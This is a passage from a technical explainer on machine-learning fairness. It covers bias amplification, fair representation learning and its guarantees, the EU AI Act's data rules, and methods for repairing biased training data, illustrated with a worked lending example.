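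This score closely matched how quickly a model learned each image during training. A model stopped early will therefore have learned the ordinary chairs better than the throne. But Jiang and colleagues studied digits, objects and animals, not groups of people. Some of their lowest-scoring images also had the wrong label, so a model trained long enough to learn every unusual case will also learn mistakes.

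*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), a study of faces, does support Hooker. It used the same celebrity photographs and trained its models for relatively long, up to 100 passes through the data, because longer training gave higher accuracy and less bias. Theoretical work described below finds that longer training can also have the opposite effect.

### Bias amplification

A model amplifies bias when its outputs are more skewed than its data. In the lending example, the north-only rule turned a 20-point gap in repayment into a 60-point gap in approvals.

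The size of that second gap depends on how the bank turns a prediction into a decision. If it instead approved applicants at random, at their area's repayment rate (56% in the north and 44% in the south), it would approve about 54% of group A and 46% of group B. The gap would be only 7 points, with the same data and predictions. But this rule would make about 493 mistakes instead of 440, so a bank that cares only about accuracy wouldn't choose it.

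A common response to amplification is to balance the data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether this works for image recognition in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). In one of their datasets, imSitu, women were shown cooking twice as often as men. Models trained on it predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

The researchers needed a measure that covered all the labels at once, so they trained a probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute, S. Their probe predicted the gender of the person in each photograph using only the photograph's labels, such as "plate" or "cooking". Its accuracy is the dataset's leakage. They trained another probe on a model's predictions to measure the model's leakage. Since the researchers gave the probes equal numbers of men and women, a score of 50% is no better than guessing. Later work mostly uses the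 term leakage for the same idea applied to representations.

A model also makes mistakes, which can hide gender by scrambling the labels. To make a fair comparison, the researchers changed correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. Amplification is then

Δ = model leakage − leakage of equally inaccurate labels

A positive value means that the predictions reveal more about gender than the correct labels would with the same amount of random error.

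The researchers next removed photographs until men and women appeared about equally often with every label. They did this for imSitu, which shows actions, and for COCO, which shows everyday objects.

| | Leakage of the correct labels | Leakage of the model | Leakage of equally inaccurate labels | Amplification, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
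| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels, but amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled features. Suppose children often appear in photographs of cooking and, across the whole dataset, appear more often with women. A model could learn to associate children with cooking and then predict cooking too often for women, even if equal numbers of men and women cook. The researchers couldn't balance the data for this because the dataset didn't record which photographs included children.

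The size of the effect is uncertain because the dataset's probe received yes-or-no labels, while the model's probe received numerical scores. A score can reveal more than a yes or no, so the model's leakage could be higher even if its final decisions were no more skewed. The balanced datasets were also much smaller, and models trained on them were less accurate.

### Why bias survives so many analyses

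Wang and colleagues' result raises a more basic question about how data carry bias. In *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, Kino Zhao (2026) points to a tension between two bodies of work. Philosophers who study data mostly reject the idea that data have essential features that every analysis preserves. What a dataset shows depends partly on what people do with it. Yet discussions of algorithmic bias often assume that social bias passes from society into data and then into models, even when developers try to remove it. It is unclear why bias would be sure to survive analysis if nothing else in a dataset is.

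One reply is that bias survives because the data contain many copies of the same information, which Dwork and colleagues call redundant encoding. If each of 101 inputs matches a person's group only 60% of the time, with independent errors, then guessing the group that most of the inputs indicate will be right about 98% of the time. If a developer deletes 50 of the inputs, the guess will still be right about 93% of the time. Group membership can therefore survive without being an essential feature of the data, as long as it is spread so widely that most analyses leave enough of it behind.

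This reply explains why a model can still infer a person's group, but not why it would treat the groups unfairly. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health care, the bias depended on which outcome the developers chose to predict for the same patients. Zhao's challenge therefore still counts against the idea that a dataset contains a fixed amount of bias that every model must inherit.

### How to separate the effects of data and design

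Defenders of the data view can point out that in the clearest experiments on digits, the design choice, private training, did harm because the data were uneven. After the researchers removed most of the 8s from the training data, private training lowered accuracy on 8s by 20 percentage points but on 2s by only one. Scarone (2026) takes the data view in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, treating fairness as a problem of managing data instead of a constraint to place on models.

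There is a simple mathematical argument for part of this view. Suppose the inputs, X, and the outcomes, Y, follow exactly the same pattern in both groups. Then any rule f that uses only X will make mistakes equally often in each:

P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = A) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = B)

A model's error rates can differ between groups only if the groups differ in some way in the data. But that difference need not be a flaw in the data, and the model's design can determine how much it affects the error rates.

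To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary both the design and the data, for example by training several designs on datasets that range from very uneven to perfectly even. If design only magnifies unevenness, its effect on the gap should disappear as the data become even. This is hard to test with real data because unrecorded differences between the groups may remain, like the children in the cooking photographs. Artificial data avoid this problem because researchers know every way the groups differ.

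Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, come closest to this experiment. They compare one model trained on both groups with separate models for each. Let R_A(f) be the average error of model f on group A. If f is the shared model and f_A and f_B are the separate ones, then

amplification = |R_B(f) − R_A(f)| / |R_B(f_B) − R_A(f_A)|

The denominator measures how much harder one group is to predict when each group has its own model. A fraction above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap.

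The researchers worked this out mathematically for a simplified neural network and checked the results on artificial data. Amplification occurred even when the groups were the same size and the data contained no misleading correlations, but it depended heavily on the model's size. Models with more adjustable weights than training examples generally amplified bias, and longer training made this worse before the effect levelled off. In smaller models, the shared model usually narrowed the gap, and longer training narrowed it further, so Hooker's advice about early stopping can't hold for every model.

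The groups in these tests were equal in size, but the correct rule for predicting the outcome still differed between them, so a shared model had to compromise. The results show that design can create a large part of a gap even when no group is short of data. They don't show that design can create a gap when the same rule is correct for every group.

Sharing a model can also help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate models did much worse on green digits than on red. A shared model did about equally well on both because it could learn the shapes of the digits from the more reliable red examples.

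Changing the data may be the wrong remedy even when a difference in the data is necessary for the unfairness. Stinson describes how school boards in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes in 2020. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, and evening it out would have required giving people new surnames. The boards could have avoided the disparity by assigning pupils in random order.

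## The argument for correcting representations

Biased records and design choices can both make a model unfair, and a developer who fixes them one at a time has to start again with each new model. Correcting the representation is meant to address both at once. If the representation of a person contains no information about their group, no model that uses only that representation can approve one group more often than another.

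Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Models trained on past records tend to repeat the unfair differences in those records.
2. A model can approve two groups at different rates only if the descriptions it receives differ between the groups.
3. A trusted party can replace the inputs, X, with a representation, Z, that hides the sensitive attribute, S, but keeps most of the other useful information.
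4. Everyone who later makes decisions about these people will use Z and nothing else.
5. Decisions are fair if each group receives positive ones at the same rate.

Conclusion: correcting the representation once makes every later decision fair.

The claim about past records gives a reason to want a correction, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A representation that hides S would equalise approval rates even if the difference came from compression or private training. But equal approval rates don't imply equal error rates. If the bank in the lending example approved all 1,000 applicants, it would be wrong about 40% of group A and 60% of group B.

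### Separating the data owner from the vendor

Dwork and colleagues used online advertising as the main example for their version of this idea. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2010 that a tracking company sorted web users into 66 market segments. The segment "White Picket Fences" covered people aged 25 to 44 with children and a median household income of just over $50,000. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor.

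In the researchers' design, the tracking company is a trusted data owner. Capital One is a vendor, and nobody has to trust it or know its aims. The owner assigns each person to a segment partly at random, and the probabilities must satisfy individual fairness, meaning that people who are alike for the purpose at hand have similar chances of landing in each segment. The measure of similarity, d, would be public. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Of the many assignments that meet this condition, the owner picks the one that best serves the vendor. A computer can find it efficiently with linear programming, a standard method of optimising under constraints.

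The vendor can't undo this protection. Suppose there are only two segments, and the owner puts one person in the first with probability 50% and a similar person there with probability 55%. Whichever cards the vendor attaches to the segments, the two people's chances of seeing any given card differ by at most five percentage points. Dwork and colleagues show that the same holds for any further processing of the segments, including random choices.

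Treating similar people similarly doesn't always equalise approval rates between groups. The Earthmover distance between groups A and B is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each member of A with a member of B. Dwork and colleagues prove that this distance equals the largest gap in approval rates that the similarity condition permits. If it is 0.1, approval rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. When the groups are far apart, and the permitted gap is therefore large, the researchers suggest requiring demographic parity and relaxing the similarity condition for pairs drawn from different groups.

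The design's practical weaknesses were that it covered only people already in the data and needed a measure of similarity that nobody had. Asking experts to compare a sample of people doesn't fully solve the lack of a measure. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), no method that learns from samples can guarantee similar treatment for every similar pair.

Zemel and colleagues addressed both weaknesses by learning the encoder from data. Their encoder can describe new people, and it also learns a limited measure of similarity. They changed the representation's goal from serving one vendor's task to keeping as much information about each person as possible, except for anything that identifies their group. They called such a representation "composable and not ad hoc", and claimed that applying any classification algorithm to it would produce a fair classifier.

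### Adding a regulator

*Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) divides the work among three parties. In its lending example, a credit bureau produces the data, a bank uses them and a government authority regulates. The bureau needs the inputs, X, and the sensitive attribute, S, to fit the encoder. It doesn't need the outcomes, Y, which is useful because the bank may want to keep its repayment records private. The bureau gives the regulator a limit on how unequal any decision could be, and gives the bank an estimate of how much useful information remains.

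The regulator needs a proven limit because testing the representation with only one model can mislead. A bank that cares only about accuracy might deliberately choose a weak model, which would miss the remaining information about group membership and make the representation look safe.

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) make a related point in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* by imagining two vendors. An indifferent vendor wants only accurate predictions, while an adversarial vendor tries to discriminate. No indifferent vendor can produce a larger gap between groups than the best adversarial one, so a producer who limits how much the adversarial vendor can discriminate also limits every other vendor.

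### Deriving the guarantee

Let g(z) be the chance that a user approves someone whose representation is z. The approval rate in group A is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = Σ g(z) × P(Z = z | S = A)

where the sum runs over all values of z. The formula for group B is the same with B in place of A. If Z is independent of S, each value of z is equally common in both groups, so the two sums are equal. This is true for every g, whether it is a simple cutoff, a neural network or a deliberate attempt to discriminate, as long as the user knows nothing else about the person.

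In practice, Z is at best nearly independent of S. Subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

gap = |Σ g(z) × [P(Z = z | S = A) − P(Z = z | S = B)]|

Since g(z) lies between 0 and 1, a user who wants the largest possible gap should approve everyone whose z is more common in A and refuse everyone else, or do the reverse. The gap that results is the total variation distance between the groups:

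TV = ½ × Σ |P(Z = z | S = A) − P(Z = z | S = B)|

A rule that uses only Z therefore can't produce a gap larger than TV. Zhao and Gordon derive this from the data-processing inequality, the general result in information theory that processing two sets of data in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart.

In the lending example, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north. The distance is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.2| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = 0.6, so a rule based on postcode alone can produce a gap of at most 60 percentage points, as it does when it approves everyone in the north and no one else.

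An encoder could reduce the distance by reporting some postcodes wrongly. Suppose it reports 150 of the 400 northerners in group A, chosen at random, as southerners, and 150 of the 400 southerners in group B as northerners. Half of each group now appears to live in the north, so the distance is zero. The table also includes an encoder that switches only 75 people in each group.

| | True postcodes | 75 switched in each group | 150 switched in each group |
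|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Gap if the bank approves only the north | 60 points | 30 points | 0 |
| Gap if the bank approves 56% of the north and 44% of the south at random | 7.2 points | 3.6 points | 0 |
| Gap if the bank approves everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Earlier, the bank equalised the north-only rule by reversing 150 decisions in each group. Changing 150 descriptions instead has the same effect on that rule and also equalises every other rule the bank might choose. However, the altered postcode no longer helps to predict repayment, because exactly half of the people in each reported area repaid. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) describes the extreme case, an encoder that outputs random values, which guarantees perfect parity but is useless.

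The guarantee applies only to what the user receives, which limits Zemel and colleagues' claim about "any" classifier. Their encoder gives each person a set of probabilities of belonging to different prototypes, or typical cases, and makes the average probabilities equal in both groups. Suppose there are two prototypes. Every member of A has a 50% chance of each, while half of B belongs to the first with certainty and the other half to the second, so the averages match. The bank learns nothing about anyone's group if it receives only a prototype drawn at random from each person's probabilities, but it can identify everyone's group if it receives the probabilities. Zemel and colleagues note that their proof relies on a linear classifier, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities.

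### Other forms of the limit

Total variation distance is hard to calculate when Z is a long list of numbers, so researchers often use a probe, the classifier that predicts S from Z. Any lending rule can double as a probe if each approval counts as a guess of "A" and each refusal as a guess of "B". Let a and b be the rule's approval rates in the two groups. As a probe, it is wrong for a share 1 − a of group A and a share b of group B. The average of these two shares is its balanced error rate, BER, so

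a − b = 1 − 2 × BER

No rule can have a lower balanced error rate (BER) than the best possible probe. The gap is therefore at most 1 − 2 × BER for that probe, as McNamara and colleagues prove. With true postcodes, the best probe is wrong for 20% of each group, which again limits the gap to 60 points.

Another version uses mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about S. With two groups of equal size, it ranges from 0 bits, when Z reveals nothing about S, to 1 bit, when Z reveals everyone's group. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) proves that limiting mutual information limits the gap for any algorithm that relies only on Z.

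Bounds of this kind can be far too loose. Suppose Z reveals group membership for 10% of the people in each group and nothing about the rest. The largest possible gap is then 10 points, but a formula McNamara and colleagues derive from the remaining uncertainty about S guarantees only that the gap is below 37 points. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that such bounds are usually too loose to provide a guarantee without sacrificing useful information.

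A small gap also doesn't guarantee an acceptable ratio between approval rates, the measure behind the 80% rule of thumb. Suppose one value of Z describes 1% of group A and nobody in group B, and everyone else in both groups is spread across the other values in the same proportions. The gap can't exceed one percentage point, but a lender that approves only people with that value will approve nobody in group B. McNamara and colleagues therefore give a separate limit for the ratio, which depends on the value of Z that most strongly indicates one group.

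Madras and colleagues extend the guarantee to equalized odds by comparing people with the same outcome. The difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates is at most the sum of two distances between the groups' representations, one measured among people who repaid and the other among people who didn't. This version requires the producer to know Y and relies on Y being a fair record. McNamara and colleagues prefer measures that ignore past outcomes when those outcomes may reflect discrimination.

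All these limits describe a whole population, but a producer has only a sample, so an encoder that appears to hide S in the data used to fit it can still reveal S in new data. Luo and colleagues therefore divide the data in two. They use the first part to fit an encoder and train a probe, and the second to calculate, with a chosen level of confidence, the largest gap the probe could produce. If that gap exceeds the user's limit, the method returns no encoder. In tests on three datasets with two or three tasks each, six competing methods either exceeded the limit at least 10% of the time or gave less accurate predictions. The guarantee still assumes that the probe is the best possible one, which training can only approximate.

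### Comparison with other remedies

Correcting the representation, adding a penalty during training and adjusting the final decisions can all achieve demographic parity. The three methods differ in who needs sensitive information and whom the public has to trust.

| | Correcting the representation | Penalty during training | Adjusting decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs to know S | The producer, when fitting the encoder | Each developer, when training a model | Each decision-maker, for every applicant |
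| Who needs to know Y | Nobody, for demographic parity | Each developer | Nobody, for demographic parity |
| Whom the public must trust | The producer and whoever checks its work | Every developer | Every decision-maker |

Some encoders also need S for each new applicant. The postcode encoder does, because it treats northerners in the two groups differently.

The main attraction of a corrected representation is that it doesn't depend on the bank caring about fairness. A penalty works only if the bank applies it, and the bank may prefer a more accurate model without one. McNamara and colleagues advise against altering the recorded outcomes for a similar reason, since a bank that wants to predict real repayments has no incentive to predict altered ones.

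This protection reduces flexibility, which can leave the public worse off. A trusted bank with the original data could choose the best balance between accuracy and equality for its own loans, but a bank that receives only Z may be unable to reach that balance. McNamara and colleagues call the shortfall the cost of mistrust. It is zero if the encoder merges only people who would have received the same decision. In their tests on census records and on criminal records from Florida, the cost of mistrust rose as the encoder hid more about the sensitive attribute.

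### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on whether its six assumptions hold in practice. Later sections test several of them.

1. The producer knows S when fitting the encoder, and has chosen the right groups. Hiding one trait doesn't hide every subgroup. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a representation that achieves parity for people with HIV but still lets an advertiser single out those who have AIDS.

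2. Demographic parity is the right aim, even though it ignores which members of each group benefit. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one community steers its most talented students into engineering and another steers them into finance. An employer that looks for economics graduates could hire from both at equal rates while overlooking the best candidates in the first.

3. The population stays the same. If the bank uses the postcode encoder in another city, where 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the north, about 56% of A and 44% of B will appear to live there. The largest possible gap rises from zero to 12.5 points.

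4. Users have no other information about the people concerned. A bank that also has the true postcodes can simply use those. It can even compare them with the altered ones and identify the group of all 300 people whose postcodes the encoder switched.

5. The audit is at least as strong as any user. Suppose Z contains two yes-or-no answers that always match for members of A and always differ for members of B, with "yes" and "no" equally common. An audit that checks each answer separately will find nothing, while a user who compares them will learn everyone's group.

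6. Nothing unfair enters later. A loan officer who meets the applicants can override the model or charge one group more. The user also chooses the outcome to predict, and a model that predicts the cost of care could still pass over the sickest patients in every group.

### The premise in European law

The European Union's AI Act applies part of this argument to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include those that assess people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry's trade body explains in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (Leaseurope, 2026). Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 10*, developers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far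 as possible, complete and free of errors.

Article 10 therefore treats biased data as a possible cause of discrimination, but it doesn't treat correcting the inputs as enough to prevent it. It sets no limit on the gap in approval rates and doesn't require a representation that hides group membership. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the quality standard to labels too, so a developer can't ignore a badly recorded outcome. The Act's standard for data also depends on a system's intended purpose, whereas a fair representation should be safe for purposes nobody has thought of yet.

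*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Article 10 used to let developers of high-risk systems process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. They may use such data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

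They also may not share the data with other parties. This could obstruct the three-party design, because a bank that relied on Article 4a couldn't send its applicants' ethnicity to a separate data producer, which would need its own lawful source.

The permission is already in force, but the amendment postponed the obligations in Article 10, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. Systems in use before those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

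## Repairing the training records

Article 10 leaves developers to decide how to correct biased data. The most direct methods edit the records before training.

### Relabelling

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method they call massaging, which changes some of the recorded outcomes, Y. For the lending example it has four steps:

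1. Train a model to estimate each past applicant's chance of repaying.
2. List the defaulters in group B, starting with the highest estimate, and the repayers in group A, starting with the lowest.
3. Change the outcome of the first M people on each list.
4. Train the final model on the edited records.

The number of changes is

M = (gap in base rates) × n_A × n_B / n

where n_A and n_B are the sizes of the groups and n is the total. Here M is 0.20 × 500 × 500 / 1,000 = 50. Afterwards the records show 250 repayments in each group and still 500 overall. No smaller number of changes would equalise the base rates while keeping that total. The method starts with the people nearest the boundary between approval and refusal because changing their outcomes should cost the least accuracy.

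That choice can backfire. If postcode is the only input, the model in step 1 rates northerners above southerners. The bank would then relabel 50 of the 60 southerners in A who repaid and 50 of the 60 northerners in B who didn't. The recorded repayment rate would rise from 56% to 66% in the north and fall from 44% to 34% in the south. A model trained on those records would still approve only the north, with the same 60-point gap between groups. Choosing each group of 50 at random would work better here, since about half the people in each area would then be recorded as having repaid.

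### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders' second method keeps every outcome and changes how much each record counts during training. A record from group s with outcome y receives the weight

w(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y)

The numerator is how common such records would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common they actually are.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
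|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Group A, defaulted | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, repaid | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Group B, defaulted | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 50% in both groups and in both the north and the south, so postcode no longer helps to predict repayment. For learning methods that can't use weights, the bank can get a similar result by deleting some records and duplicating others until each row has 250. In a version called preferential sampling, it deletes and duplicates the records nearest the boundary.

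Reweighing worked on postcode because postcode had no effect on repayment within either group. Suppose instead that 60% of A and 40% of B have high incomes, and that everyone with a high income repays and nobody else does. The weights are the same as before, but a model trained on the weighted records still learns to approve only people with high incomes. It approves 60% of A and 40% of B, so the gap doesn't change. The weights remove the link between group and outcome only in the training records, and applicants from A are still more likely to have high incomes.

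Real data usually fall between these extremes. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on census records of 48,842 Americans, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They used a decision tree, which reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. The share of men predicted to have high incomes was 16.48 percentage points higher than the share of women. Deleting the sex column left a gap of 16.65 points. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

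Editing the records had more effect on models that respond strongly to small changes in their data, such as decision trees, than on more stable ones. In a test with a method that classifies each person by the most similar past cases, using more cases made the results more accurate but less equal. The same repaired records can therefore produce different gaps depending on the model, as in the experiments on model design.

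### Quantile repair

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, change the inputs, X, and leave the outcomes alone. For each numerical input, they find a person's rank within their own group and replace the person's value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint:

x′ = ½ × [Q_A(r) + Q_B(r)]

Here r is the person's rank, and Q_A(r) and Q_B(r) are the values at that rank in groups A and B. The table applies this to the incomes of five applicants from each group.

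| Rank within group | Income in A | Income in B | Repaired income in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | $30,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $26,000 | $33,000 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $34,000 | $42,000 |
| 4 | $60,000 | $44,000 | $52,000 |
| 5 (highest) | $90,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |

If the bank approves everyone with at least $45,000, it accepts three people from A and one from B on the original figures. On the repaired figures it accepts the top two earners in each group.

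After the repair, the applicant from A who earns $60,000 appears to earn $52,000, while the applicant from B with the same income appears to earn $75,000. The bank must also know each new applicant's group to calculate the repaired figure. Using group membership this way may be illegal in some settings. Feldman and colleagues point to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion exam for firefighters. The employer discarded the results because of their racial disparity, and the US Supreme Court ruled that doing so was disparate treatment.

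A bank can make a partial repair by moving each value only part of the way:

x_λ = (1 − λ) × x + λ × x′

With λ = 0.5, the two people who earn $60,000 would appear to earn $56,000 and $67,500.

The method requires inputs with a natural order, so it can't repair postcodes. It also repairs one input at a time, so combinations of inputs can still reveal a person's group. Suppose there are five people in each group, and debt rises with income in group A but falls with income in group B. After repair, incomes look the same in both groups and so do debts. But only the middle income paired with the middle debt occurs in both groups, so a model that uses both inputs could identify the group of the other eight people.

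Feldman and colleagues measured how much accuracy was lost to repair by averaging a model's accuracy on people with the positive outcome and its accuracy on people with the negative one. On the census records, full repair for sex reduced this average from about 74% to 72%. Repairing for sex and race together reduced it about as much as the more harmful of the two repairs did alone. On 1,000 German credit records, grouped into younger and older applicants, repair reduced the average from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Both datasets failed the 80% rule of thumb before repair and passed it afterward.

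The researchers scored these models against the original outcomes. They point out that if past decisions were discriminatory, some loss of accuracy may be desirable, because the model no longer reproduces those decisions.

### Balancing images and captions

These methods require a table with one row per person and a column for S. The datasets used to train modern image and language models contain billions of items and no such column, so engineers have to detect group membership automatically.

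Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 models to study balancing at this scale. CLIP is a type of model that learns to match images with captions. It can then sort images into categories that nobody specified in advance. The researchers detected gender and occupation in each image and caption, then gave each pair a weight, q, between 0 and 1. They chose the weights so that

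average of q × (s − π) ≈ 0 and average of q × (s − π) × y ≈ 0

where s is 1 if the pair shows a woman, π is the desired share of women, and y is 1 if the pair shows a given occupation. The first condition gives women the desired share of the whole collection, and the second gives them the same share of each occupation. The researchers used q as the chance of keeping each pair, and kept about 90% of the data.

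Also removing the correlation between gender and possible proxies, such as computers and briefcases, made the original CLIP models less likely to guess "man" for images that gave no evidence of gender. But it weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the weights couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

Their largest comparison used SigLIP (a later design) and data they had already filtered for quality. They showed each model one image of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a particular job. The table gives the largest gap for any single job between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

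| Source of test images | Gap without balancing | Gap with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

Balancing removed only 12% to 28% of the gap. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model's top five caption choices included a correct one 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. With the original CLIP design and less heavily filtered data, balancing improved recognition but made the models worse at matching images with captions. The researchers traced the decline to the removal of many pictures of people, who appear in over 40% of the images in one of the matching tests.

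The effect may be limited partly because gender and occupation are also linked in less obvious ways. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a simple formula predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion from how often each gender appeared alongside particular words. The rest could come from indirect associations or from the models themselves. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough, and recommend combining it with corrections during and after training.

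### Swapping gendered terms

When the training records are text, engineers can also write the missing examples. For each sentence such as "he is a surgeon", they add "she is a surgeon". Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this approach on small language models that learn from about 100 million words. Each experiment took around 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT, an older and larger model. They measured bias with two standard tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which record how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

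Words for men made up 2.07% of the training text and words for women 1.03%. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every gendered sentence made the text 59% longer. This clearly reduced bias, and with enough training the model performed almost as well as the original. To check that the extra length wasn't responsible, the researchers trained another model on text that instead duplicated an equal number of randomly chosen sentences. Its performance fell by a similar amount, but its bias fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the swaps reduced the bias, at least on these two tests. Scores on such tests only weakly predict how a model behaves in a real application.

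Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited the data for a short stretch of the training of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. They identified professions for which a partly trained version showed gender bias. They then changed the pronouns to the less stereotypical gender in the next batch of documents that mentioned those professions, and repeated that part of the training. Bias fell in both the smaller and larger models, for professions associated with men and for those associated with women. Some bias remained, and because the experiment covered only an early stage of training, it doesn't establish whether the improvement would last through the rest.

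*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports a smaller test in which swapping pronouns reduced the difference in a classifier's accuracy between male and female examples from 7.2 percentage points to 0.7. Having a language model rewrite the sentences reduced it to 1.9 points. Overall accuracy "dipped to 95.6%" with pronoun swapping. These figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives 95.6% as the accuracy for female examples and 96.3% for male ones. The overall figure could match the female one only if almost all the examples were female.

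### Filtering

Developers already filter training text to remove spam and poor writing, and some also remove toxic language, hoping to reduce bias. Trhlik and colleagues found that deleting every toxic or hateful sentence, about 3.4% of their text, significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much. When they instead used a larger language model to rewrite the toxic sentences, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest the larger model may have introduced its own biases.

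General quality filters have less predictable effects. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text. One filter kept the 10% of documents that a classifier rated highest. On the Falcon+CC collection, it raised the CrowS-Pairs bias score by 3.70 percentage points. On DCLM-Baseline, it lowered that score by 1.85 points but raised the StereoSet bias score by 1 point. Removing text from Reddit reduced gender bias on both tests but moved the scores for race in opposite directions.

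Some of these changes may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models' CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points overall and by 19.44 points for stereotypes about physical appearance. A developer who compares one model before filtering with one after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the filter.

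The study gives a stronger reason to repair data early. In one version of OLMo 2, most of the increase in bias occurred within the first 7% of the main training run, and later stages had little effect on the overall level. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that late repair was also limited in image models. A final period of training on balanced data corrected a general preference for one gender, but it weakened the link between gender and occupation only in proportion to its length.

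### Synthetic records

When a group has too few records of one kind, developers can generate artificial ones. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, work out when this narrows the gap in true positive rates between groups, which is the aim of equal opportunity.

Suppose the bank adds 250 synthetic repayers to group B, so that B's base rate rises to A's 60%. For people with input x, this changes the odds of repayment in the data to

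new odds = old odds × [1 + (OR − 1) × w_B(x)]

OR is the odds of repayment in A divided by the odds in B, which is 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25. The term w_B(x) is group B's share of the original repayers with that input. In the south, B has 160 of the 220 repayers, so the odds rise from 0.79 to 1.5. In the north, B has 40 of the 280, and the odds rise from 1.27 to 1.5. A model that uses only postcode now approves everyone. The gap in true positive rates falls from 60 points to zero, but mistakes on the original 1,000 applicants rise from 440 to 500.

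A more thorough version adds records until all four combinations of group and outcome are equally common. In the lending example, that means adding 100 synthetic defaulters to A and 100 synthetic repayers to B. Ma and colleagues prove that this narrows the gap under certain conditions, but exact balance may not give the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They therefore propose trying different amounts of synthetic data, testing each on real records, and choosing the amount that gives the smallest gap with acceptable accuracy.

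Their guarantees also depend on how closely the synthetic records resemble real ones. *MedEqualizer* (2025) tested three generators on hospital records and found that they distorted the patient population in different ways. One produced far too few White patients who survived, especially older women, while another produced enough or too many. A developer who uses synthetic data to correct one imbalance could therefore introduce another.

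### Errors that repair can't detect

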